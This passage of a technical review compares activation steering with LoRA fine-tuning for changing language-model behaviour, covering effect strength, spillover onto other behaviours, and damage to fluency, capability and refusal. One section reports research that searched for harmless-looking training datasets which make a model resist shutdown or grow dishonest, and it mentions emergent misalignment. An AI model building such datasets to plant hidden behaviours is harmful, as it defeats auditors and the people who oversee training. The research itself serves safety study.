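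The comparison with LoRA has two weaknesses. SKOP uses 4,000 extra examples to find the directions in step 2, and a quarter of them come from GSM8K, one of the benchmarks used to measure side effects. Examples from a single other subject still helped, so this overlap explains only part of SKOP's advantage. The more serious weakness is that the adapter is probably not a good example of what LoRA can do. It modified only the query and key matrices, and it lowered the arithmetic score by 46 points while raising truthfulness by only 9.

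### Strength and the behaviours that steer badly

The target behaviour is usually strongest at an intermediate steering coefficient, because a small one changes little and a very large one ruins the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, personas such as a pirate or a vegan, formatting, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100. As the coefficient increased, the behaviour grew stronger, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

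Gröger and colleagues found the same peak for trained vectors and measured how narrow it is. Across the four traits in their study, the average gain was 0.434 at the vector's trained length, but only 0.077 at half that length and 0.140 at twice that length. At four times the trained length, the gain had vanished. At half the trained length, the steered activations were about as close to the original model's activations as those are to each other. Beyond the trained length, they moved further away and the behaviour weakened. The effect on bullet points was less sensitive to length, and more than half of it remained at twice the trained length.

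Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model whom or what to be.

| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering works for dispositions and fails for behaviours that need specific knowledge, such as facts about Marie Curie's life. The low score for public figures is the best-supported part of this conclusion, since that group also came last when they varied the coefficient. The rest of the ranking is less stable, because in that experiment personas and formatting peaked higher than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. The high scores also need some caution, because steered answers averaged only 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering raised the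 hallucination rating by more than 60 points over prompting, but a judge may well mistake incoherent text for fabrication.

How strongly steering changed a behaviour was hard to predict. The strength of the effect had almost no correlation (−0.045) with the distance between positive and negative activations. More examples improved steering. For the vegan persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose.

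Gröger and colleagues' results suggest that extraction causes part of these failures. Their extracted vectors also failed on the pirate persona and on French, but a constant vector they trained for the same model produced both to some degree. The model could evidently already produce both behaviours, and the difference of means pointed in the wrong direction.

### Why the studies disagree

The results vary more with how the researchers obtained the steering vector than with anything else. On the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, with the same prompts and judge, the best extracted vector scored 0.207, the trained vectors 0.867 and LoRA 0.914. Training the vector closed 93% of the gap between extraction and LoRA.

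The trained vector that came last in *AXBENCH*, with an average of 0.026, seems to contradict this. It acted at one layer instead of all of them, which may account for some of the difference. Its length may also have contributed. Wu and colleagues let training set the length, then multiplied the vector by a range of strengths at test time, as they did for the other methods. The useful range is narrow, so many of those strengths may have been far outside it. ReFT-r1, which keeps the direction at length 1 and varies the coefficient during training, did not have this problem. No study has directly tested whether the vector's length contributed to its low score.

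The LoRA baselines differ almost as much as the vectors. At layer 20 of the 2B model, LoRA scored 0.641 for Wu and colleagues, and 0.914 when Gröger and colleagues put adapters on every linear matrix and tried four learning rates. Gröger and colleagues used different requests and answers half as long, but the difference of means scored the same in both experiments, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The original benchmark therefore probably underestimated LoRA, and the adapter in Luo and colleagues' experiments may be weak for the same reason. Tuning can also limit other methods. Under Gröger and colleagues' protocol, full fine-tuning reached only 0.718 accuracy on the 17 tasks, below LoRA, although it can make any weight change that LoRA can.

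Rank matters much less. LoRA's accuracy on those tasks varied by 0.003 between rank 1 and rank 64, and Hsu and colleagues saw no consistent gain from higher ranks with ten examples. The choice of which matrices to adapt is more likely to explain differences, because the three groups chose differently. One adapted every linear matrix, another only the last MLP matrix of each layer, and the third only the queries and keys.

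Yang and colleagues found that steering works better than LoRA on small datasets, which fits the results with ten examples per task. Luo and colleagues report that SKOP had an advantage at every training set size they tried, so dataset size doesn't fully explain that advantage. In their experiments, more data made the adapter worse on the unrelated benchmarks, which again suggests a problem with its training.

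The kind of behaviour may explain some of the remaining difference. Truthfulness, power-seeking and corrigibility are dispositions, which Bas and Novak found easiest to steer. In *AXBENCH* the model has to bring up a particular subject, which is closer to the behaviours they found hard to steer.

LoRA has a clearer advantage when the original model lacks the skill. Gröger and colleagues trained steering vectors and LoRA adapters to make models count the vowels in a list of invented words and give the remainder after dividing the count by 3. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33 on this task. On Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors reached 0.37, a rank-8 adapter 0.43 and a rank-64 adapter 0.55, so a higher rank helped in this case. A simple classifier also failed to predict the answer from the original model's activations. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, the vectors never succeeded on a rule where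 such a classifier had failed.

The same pattern appeared in training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which were tested on answering in languages that use 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of the scripts, and steering vectors could do so in 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, LoRA worked for all 42 and the vectors for 38 to 41. By then the model had learned the scripts itself, so adding a constant vector was enough to make it use them.

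## Specificity: whether other behaviours change as well

LoRA's usually larger effect would be less useful if it also changed more of the behaviours a developer wants to keep. Ostermann and colleagues' ratings of adaptation methods suggest that it might. For specificity, they give every kind of steering they rate a plus, full fine-tuning a minus, and LoRA a zero, which means that the evidence is mixed or scarce, or that results depend on the task.

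The ratings summarise earlier publications, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". For difference-of-means vectors, they cite results in which CAA lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by only 2–4%. They point out that a developer can choose which layers and tokens a trained intervention changes, and that each autoencoder feature represents one concept. LoRA gets a zero because it adapts the model to a whole task and offers no fine-grained control over single behaviours.

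None of this evidence compares the two methods directly. A knowledge test can't show whether a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy also makes the model curt, and the other arguments are about how the methods work rather than how they change the model's output. Ostermann and colleagues themselves list unintended effects on other attributes as an open problem for steering.

Specificity needs separate tests for whether other behaviours change and whether the target behaviour changes in the wrong contexts. A model made less sycophantic could fail the first test by becoming terse, or the second by disputing true claims.

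### How many behaviours one vector changes

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others. They listed 67 behaviours, such as initiative, empathy and the use of analogies, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own behaviour. For each vector, the researchers then did the following:

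1. They found the widest range of coefficients at which the text didn't degenerate.
2. They steered at five coefficients in that range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at every coefficient. The prompts came from six contexts, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear.
3. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
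4. For each behaviour and prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the coefficient rose. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range.

The results form a cross-effect matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the change in behaviour j when the vector for behaviour i goes from one end of its range to the other.

Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal entries were statistically significant, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward clear explanations of policies raised initiative by 1.09 points. The vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. In a small control experiment, steering with random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed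 the scores by only about 0.007.

The exact counts depend on the judge. A second model from another family ranked the answers in nearly the same order, but one researcher's blind ratings reached the required agreement with the judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

Many of the changes are also related. A single pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A vector that pushes toward elaboration raises initiative and depth of explanation and lowers concision. Counting these as separate side effects makes steering look less specific than it is. However, about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data, and answer length explained at most 19% of the effects.

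### Predicting the changes before steering

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors is a weak predictor of how steering one behaviour affects the other. It explained at most 19% of the variation in effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions of the measure explained 23%.

One reason for the poor fit is that the effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both signs correctly for these pairs. But most pairs agreed in sign, so asymmetry can't be the only reason.

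The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 answers from the unsteered model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix:

1. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at another layer four or five layers later. Have the judge score the answers on all 67 behaviours.
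2. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering vector vᵢ by W to estimate how it will look at the later layer, and compare the result with each probe:

   predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)ᵀrⱼ

Under this formula, the predicted effects of steering toward each of two behaviours on the other can have opposite signs. Suppose Wv is (1, 0) for thoroughness and (−0.2, 1) for disclosing uncertainty, and the corresponding probes are (1, −0.3) and (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness then has a predicted effect on disclosure of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering toward disclosure has a predicted effect on thoroughness of −0.2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = −0.5.

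For vectors whose effects were withheld from the method, the predicted and measured rankings of the affected behaviours had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise limited the highest possible correlation to between 0.83 and 0.91. Among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. A simple list of which behaviours tend to react to steering was better at picking out the largest effects, but compiling it requires a measured matrix.

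A developer can therefore use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but not as a substitute for testing. The probes could also help with an adapter, by recording the average shift it causes at the later layer and comparing that shift with each rⱼ. Ong and colleagues applied this variant only to steering, where it worked about as well as the forecast.

### Spillover onto sycophancy, morality and politics

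Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked at behaviours that matter for safety. They applied five steering methods, including CAA, to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In separate experiments, they steered the models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less and to show less bias. They used 17 datasets in all and summarised the changes on those outside the target as

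entanglement = √[mean of (steered score − original score)²]

The differences are squared, so improvements count as much as losses. A high value means that steering changed the model's behaviour a lot, but not necessarily for the worse.

Entanglement was highest for moral and political judgement and for social behaviours, which were sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. The highest averages were above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. This weakens the case for rating specificity by MMLU scores, since a model can keep its reasoning ability while its social behaviour changes.

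The direction of the spillover was hard to predict. Steering the models to answer harmful requests consistently made them more sycophantic. In Llama 3.1 8B it also led to much more explicit bias and worse moral judgement, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it barely affected either. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a given text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

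Siu and colleagues tried two ways of limiting these effects. By default, they rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tested conditional steering, which adds the vector only when the activations for a prompt resemble those for the target behaviour. For harmful requests, conditional steering kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and brought entanglement closer to the filtered level. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary prompts the researchers had used to set the threshold for adding the vector. Conditional steering against hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B still made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

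Earlier fine-tuning may make steering less specific. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a problem that an aggregate score can hide. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more. The result doesn't apply to every fine-tuned model, since Siu and colleagues often changed the target behaviour successfully in instruction-tuned models. Still, anyone who adds a vector to a model that already has an adapter should measure its specificity again.

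### What fine-tuning changes besides its target

The best-known failure of specificity in fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training data makes a model misbehave far outside the training domain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training on insecure code can cause this. Some researchers think that such data selects a different persona that the model already contains, while others attribute the effect to the geometry of the model's activations or to ordinary learning from the data.

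*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a more recent one, in which Anthropic found that a dataset on business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Insecure code might make an auditor suspicious, but business skills look harmless. Ye and colleagues therefore searched for datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause behaviour readers wouldn't expect. They looked for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, reacting emotionally to criticism and speaking as if living in the 19th century.

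The researchers generated candidate datasets in several ways. One was an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly edited descriptions of datasets and the best ones were kept. Another was to train a model by reinforcement learning to rewrite ordinary responses. Each dataset had about 150 prompts with responses, and the researchers tested it by training a LoRA adapter for Qwen 3 1.7B on it. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 raised the intended behaviour above its normal rate, according to a separate judge. One of these consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with a string of apologies.

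People found these effects hard to predict. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers examples from some of the datasets and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Ye and colleagues think that training made the small model more likely to engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a stock refusal. If so, one general change in how the model responds affected several scores at once, much like the shift between elaborate and terse answers in steering.

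Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for these cases, so the number of datasets can't be used to estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning goes wrong. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. Still, the study shows that reading the training data isn't enough to rule out unwanted changes. The researchers didn't compute steering vectors from the same data, so their results don't show whether steering would avoid those changes.

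### Refusing the right requests

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared how well steering and weight changes limit their effects to the intended contexts. They wanted a model to refuse more requests in one harmful category, such as crime, without refusing harmless ones. Their method fine-tunes two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one with refusals as responses and the other with compliant answers. It then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model's weights.

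They restricted the change to the last matrix of each MLP. In the full method, they also applied a mask that limited changes to the 15–20% of these matrices' columns that contributed most to refusal. They tuned all methods to refuse a similar share of harmful requests and counted refusals of harmless ones. The table shows the results for crime, in percent.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
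|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 | 1.2 | 34.8 | 0.4 |
| Steering | 84.6 | 25.0 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| Conditional steering | 81.8 | 1.8 | 78.4 | 19.4 |
| Weight change without mask | 86.0 | 15.4 | 83.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight change with mask | 83.6 | 2.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

Plain steering was by far the least selective method, which is not surprising because it added a general refusal direction to every prompt. A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, as in the backdoor experiment, but gradient descent had fitted that vector to examples of both conditions. Conditional steering almost completely corrected plain steering's poor selectivity on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma 3 4B. The mask made the weight change much more selective on Llama 3.1 8B but had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B, where the weight change was already selective.

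Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of their masked method under a limit on refusals of harmless prompts, but tuned the other methods only on harmful prompts, which favours their own method. They also ran everything with a single random seed. But the gap between 68.0% and 2.8% is probably too large to be due to either problem.

The comparison is weaker evidence about LoRA, because these weight changes aren't low-rank adapters. Kasliwal and colleagues did train a LoRA adapter on refusals alone, and it refused harmless requests too. They cite this failure as a reason to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, since a test with only harmful prompts would have missed it. Such an adapter's training data contains no requests that it should answer, so its training loss doesn't reward selectivity. However, the masked method also trained only on harmful prompts and stayed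 selective, so a lack of harmless examples doesn't always lead to this failure.

The masked change was much less specific to its category. After the change for crime, Llama 3.1 8B refused all the prompts on legal topics in SORRY-Bench, a separate test of refusals, up from 65%. On health topics, refusals rose from 50% to 90%. Kasliwal and colleagues welcome this as useful transfer, which it is for a developer who wants a generally safer model, but it is a failure for one who wants stricter rules on crime and unchanged answers about health. The masks for different categories overlapped heavily, which suggests that the model uses much the same weights for all these refusals.

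### A cross-effect matrix for both methods

The claim that steering is more specific than LoRA needs a test in which both methods change the target behaviour equally. Ong and colleagues measured each vector over its own range of strengths, and they included no adapters. Siu and colleagues also tested only steering, and Ye and colleagues only adapters. Kasliwal and colleagues roughly matched the target effect, but for refusal alone. None of these groups built a full matrix for both methods, which could work as follows:

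1. List the behaviours, including some close to each target. For sycophantic agreement, these would be genuine agreement and flattery, plus a general trait such as elaborateness.
2. Build a vector and an adapter for every behaviour from the same examples.
3. On validation prompts, adjust each vector's coefficient and each adapter's scale until both change their own behaviour by the same amount, such as 0.5 points on a four-point scale. If one method can't reach this without ruining the text, report that and leave the behaviour out for both.
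4. On test prompts, score every behaviour with and without each intervention. The difference in the average score is the entry in the matrix.
5. Compare the two matrices row by row.

The following invented rows show a vector and an adapter that both reduce sycophantic agreement.

| Method | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Flattery | Elaborateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
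| Adapter | −0.50 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Applying Siu and colleagues' formula to the last three columns gives 0.22 for the vector and 0.26 for the adapter, so the vector looks slightly more specific. But the adapter leaves genuine agreement almost unchanged, and the developer may welcome less flattery. A single score can't replace the row, because the formula weights all behaviours equally and counts every change as unwanted.

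Large matrices also produce false positives. With 67 behaviours there are 67 × 66 = 4,422 off-diagonal entries, and at the usual 5% threshold about 221 would appear significant by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Testing each intervention at one strength, with their 96 prompts and four answers per prompt, would require 67 × 96 × 4 = 25,728 answers for each method, plus the search for that strength and the training of 67 adapters.

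To show whether the target behaviour changes only where it should, the matrix needs separate entries for contexts where the change is wanted and contexts where it isn't, which takes more prompts. Ong and colleagues used 16 per context. When they repeated the measurement on Gemma 3 4B with different prompts, the deviations of single contexts from the average effect correlated at only 0.28 between the two measurements. Their data can show that a vector changes another behaviour, but can't reliably show in which contexts.

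## Side effects on fluency, capability and refusal

Activation steering and LoRA fine-tuning can both make a model worse at things unrelated to the target behaviour. Steering disturbs the activations at every token, so a strong vector can make the text less fluent. Fine-tuning usually keeps the text fluent but can weaken abilities that the training examples don't cover.

### Where the damage comes from

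If the added vector αv is perpendicular to an activation h and has η times its length, the sum is √(1 + η²) times as long as h and points arctan(η) away from it. At η = 0.2, which Raj used to compare layers, the activation becomes 2% longer and turns by 11 degrees. At η = 1, it becomes 41% longer and turns by 45 degrees. The normalisation step before each attention or MLP sublayer scales the sum back to a standard length, so h reaches the next computation at 1/√(1 + η²) of its usual strength, or 71% when η = 1.

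*Steering Without Side Effects* (Cooper Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the loss of quality to activations that the model never encountered in training. Xu and colleagues' factor D(m) describes the same decline. The decline matters more in long answers, because steering acts at every token and the model continues from its own text, including its mistakes. If steering added a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, about 10% of 100-token answers would contain one.

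LoRA training raises the probability of every token in the example responses, so if those responses are fluent, an adapter that produced garbled text for the same prompts would have a high loss. But damage to the model's arithmetic or refusals doesn't affect the loss if no example contains arithmetic or a harmful request. Computing a steering vector as a difference of means involves no check on the resulting text. A vector trained with the same loss on the same examples has the same protection against garbled text as the adapter, at least at the strength used in training.

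### SteerScope's eleven side effects

SteerScope, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these side effects. Its 23 methods comprise 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Of its 15 measures, one is the presence of the target concept, three concern data and transfer to other languages, and eleven are side effects:

| Area | Measures |
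|---|---|
| Text | Fluency, relevance to the user's instruction |
| Ability | General knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), easy mathematics problems (MATH), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) |
| Safety and reliability | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA), two measures of social bias (BBQ), harmful requests answered and harmless requests refused (both JailbreakBench) |

For each measure, Yang and colleagues take the loss compared with the original model and divide it by the measure's range. The composite is the average:

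composite = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j / range of measure j)

A composite of 0.10 means the model lost an average of 10% of the range. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can offset losses elsewhere.

On both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the generated prompt also had a larger composite. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, trains a direction for every layer and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods with adjustable strength, the composite grew with the concept score. Extracted vectors generally had a worse trade-off between the two than trained interventions, which fits the difference in what each method optimises.

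Giving all eleven measures equal weight is somewhat arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were nearly equal, almost no set put another method ahead of the prompt on both concept score and side effects. When a few measures had most of the weight, this happened in 11% of sets for the 2B model and 8% for the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

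The paper plots LoRA's composite without giving its value, but the test with random weights narrows down what it could be. In that test, LoRA did not beat the prompt on both concept effect and side effects. It had the stronger concept effect on the 2B model, so its composite there is almost certainly larger than the prompt's. On the 9B model its concept effect was weaker, so the test can't show which of the two had fewer side effects.

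### LoRA and the difference of means in English

Yang and colleagues report LoRA's effect on relevance and fluency. The table shows changes from the original model for 50 text concepts with English prompts, on scales from 0 to 2. S-PSR is a version of A-PSR that acts at a single layer.

| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
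|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.765 | 0.304 | 0.019 | 1.453 | 0.514 | −0.026 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| S-PSR | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.377 | 1.223 | 0.326 | 0.142 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| Difference of means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |

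On the 2B model, LoRA raised the concept score more than three times as much as the difference of means did, with a similar loss of relevance and about a ninth of the loss of fluency. For each point gained in concept score, fluency fell by 0.83 points with the difference of means and 0.03 with LoRA. The gap was much smaller on the 9B model, where fluency fell by 0.30 and 0.13 points respectively.

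LoRA's loss of relevance probably comes from its training examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the positive responses under instructions to include the concept even if the response as a whole became less coherent. An adapter trained on such responses learns to write fluent sentences that are off the subject, which matches its scores. The fixed prompt, which instructs the model to mention the concept even when it is unrelated to the question, reduced relevance by exactly as much as LoRA on the 2B model. A developer whose examples answer the user's question properly should expect a smaller loss.

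The choice of layer explains part of the difference in fluency. A-PSR and S-PSR use the same training method and data, but on the 2B model S-PSR lost more than five times as much fluency while expressing the concept less. On the 9B model, the two were much closer. In the 2B model, S-PSR and the difference of means both acted at layer 20, which is probably too late. Applying the difference of means at an earlier layer might therefore have damaged that model's text less.

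LoRA's learning rate may have put it at a disadvantage on the 9B model. The rate was 0.005, more than five times the rate for the 2B model. Most of the strong methods expressed the concept better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, but LoRA expressed it less and lost more fluency. Too high a learning rate could explain both results. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA's results were sensitive to the learning rate.

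Relevance and fluency are also only two of the eleven measures in the composite. For A-PSR on the 2B model, their losses in the table, divided by the range, add up to 0.242 + 0.034 = 0.276, while a composite of 0.11 corresponds to a total loss of 11 × 0.11 = 1.21. The other nine measures therefore account for about three quarters of the damage on the 2B model, and for nearly 90% on the 9B model. Both figures are approximate because the composite also covers concepts that aren't in the table. A model fine-tuned with LoRA could likewise write fluently and still have lost some of its knowledge or mathematical ability.

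The fluency scores have limits. GPT-4o mini graded answers of at most 128 tokens, which is too short to show whether a model starts repeating itself later. Wu and colleagues had earlier compared GPT-4o mini's grades with human grades on 30 answers, each graded by five people. The correlation was 0.58, about the same as the correlation among the human raters (0.57).

Some weak interventions improved measures unrelated to the concept. On the 2B model, several vectors raised MMLU accuracy slightly at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Side effects must therefore depend on the content of the vector as well as the size of the disturbance, since reversing a vector doesn't change that size. A developer can't predict them from η alone.

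### How far a vector can go

Raj's rule for choosing a strength, the largest effect within a fixed loss of accuracy, also shows how far a vector can go. The three benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Raj takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change on each, and a coefficient is allowed if

lowest of the three lower ends ≥ −ε

where ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Plotting the largest effect among the allowed coefficients against ε gives what Raj calls a behaviour–capability frontier.

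Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases. At a limit of 1 point, the only allowed coefficient in 32 of them was zero, which means no steering. This was true of only one case at 3 points and none at 5. Relaxing the limit from 3 to 5 points raised the share of non-zero settings that held up on new questions only from 73% to 77%.

Whether a vector meets the strictest limit, a loss below 1 point, depends partly on the size of the benchmark. Suppose that on a 1,500-question test, steering turns right answers into wrong ones on 2% of the questions and wrong answers into right ones on another 2%. Accuracy doesn't change, but its standard error is about √(0.04/1,500) = 0.5 points, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about −1.0 and the vector narrowly passes or fails. A developer who wants to guarantee a loss below 1 point needs a larger test, whether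 they use steering or LoRA.

The settings that Raj chose under the 3-point limit did more harm on tests that the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.6%. The rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with η, so larger vectors did more damage. The arithmetic result is less certain in any single case because Raj used only 64 problems, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

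The limit probably failed to protect arithmetic because its three benchmarks all ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas an arithmetic problem requires a written solution with steering active throughout. Raj did not test adapters, but LoRA can damage arithmetic too. Luo and colleagues' adapter lowered GSM8K accuracy by 46 points, although it was probably poorly trained.

### Text quality at an equal effect

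Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a steering vector, a LoRA adapter and a simple prompt to make Llama 3.1 8B express chosen emotions. At some settings, the three methods produced the intended emotion about equally often in free-form answers, so the quality of their text, which GPT-4o graded from 1 to 5, can be compared.

| Method | Intended emotion in free answers (%) | Intended emotion chosen from a list (%) | Fluency | Coherence |
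|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt without examples | 74.6 | 100.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Difference of means, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| LoRA | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The adapter's text was half a point better than the vector's on both measures and nearly as fluent as the original model's. The vector did far better when the model had to name its current emotion, so its effect was broader. Some of the difference in quality may come from the data, because the vector used GoEmotions, a collection of texts that people had labelled by emotion, while the adapter used neutral sentences paired with emotional versions.

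In the same study, the choice of layers had a large effect on fluency when extracted vectors were used. Vectors made from GoEmotions classifier weights produced the intended emotion in 74.5% of answers, with a fluency of 4.3, when added at layers 16 and 17. Adding them at all layers reduced these figures to 69.9% and 1.6.

The coefficients help to explain this collapse, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. The two-layer version added a vector of length 5 twice, for a total length of at most 10. The all-layer version added a vector of length 0.55 at each of 32 layers, for a total of up to 17.6 if the vectors point the same way. A-PSR also acts at every layer, but training adjusts all its directions together, so it can avoid this build-up.

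Text quality also suffered when LoRA was trained with DPO. The best DPO version scored only 57.8% on free answers, and its coherence of 3.8 was no better than the steering vector's. LoRA's advantage in fluency therefore depends on the training loss as well as the adapter.

### Refusal can change when knowledge doesn't

A model may keep its fluency and knowledge while becoming more or less willing to answer harmful requests. Tang and colleagues found large changes in refusal when they audited preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method in 2025 because it preserves MMLU accuracy, but they had not tested refusal.

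Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, with vector coefficients from 0 to 3. One of the three safety tests was HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the results for hallucination.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, coefficient 0 (%) | Harmful requests answered, coefficient 3 (%) | Hallucination, coefficient 3 (%) |
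|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The vector changed refusal much more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to suppress. Most of the change in refusal happened at coefficients up to 1.25, where all three models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. The vector is therefore unlikely to have simply prevented the models from learning from the data.

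The improvement in refusal probably made up for damage from fine-tuning. Without a vector, the models trained on sycophancy answered only 8%, 20% and 48% of the harmful requests, in the order of the table. Training on hallucination apparently weakened refusal a great deal, even though hallucinating and answering harmful requests seem to have little in common. Tang and colleagues didn't run the safety tests on the original models, so the size of this damage is unknown.

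For sycophancy, the changes in refusal were mostly smaller, and their direction varied between safety tests. On Llama, the share of harmful requests answered on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the share of unsafe prompts answered on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the HarmBench share was unchanged at 48%, but the XSTest share rose from 42% to 59%.

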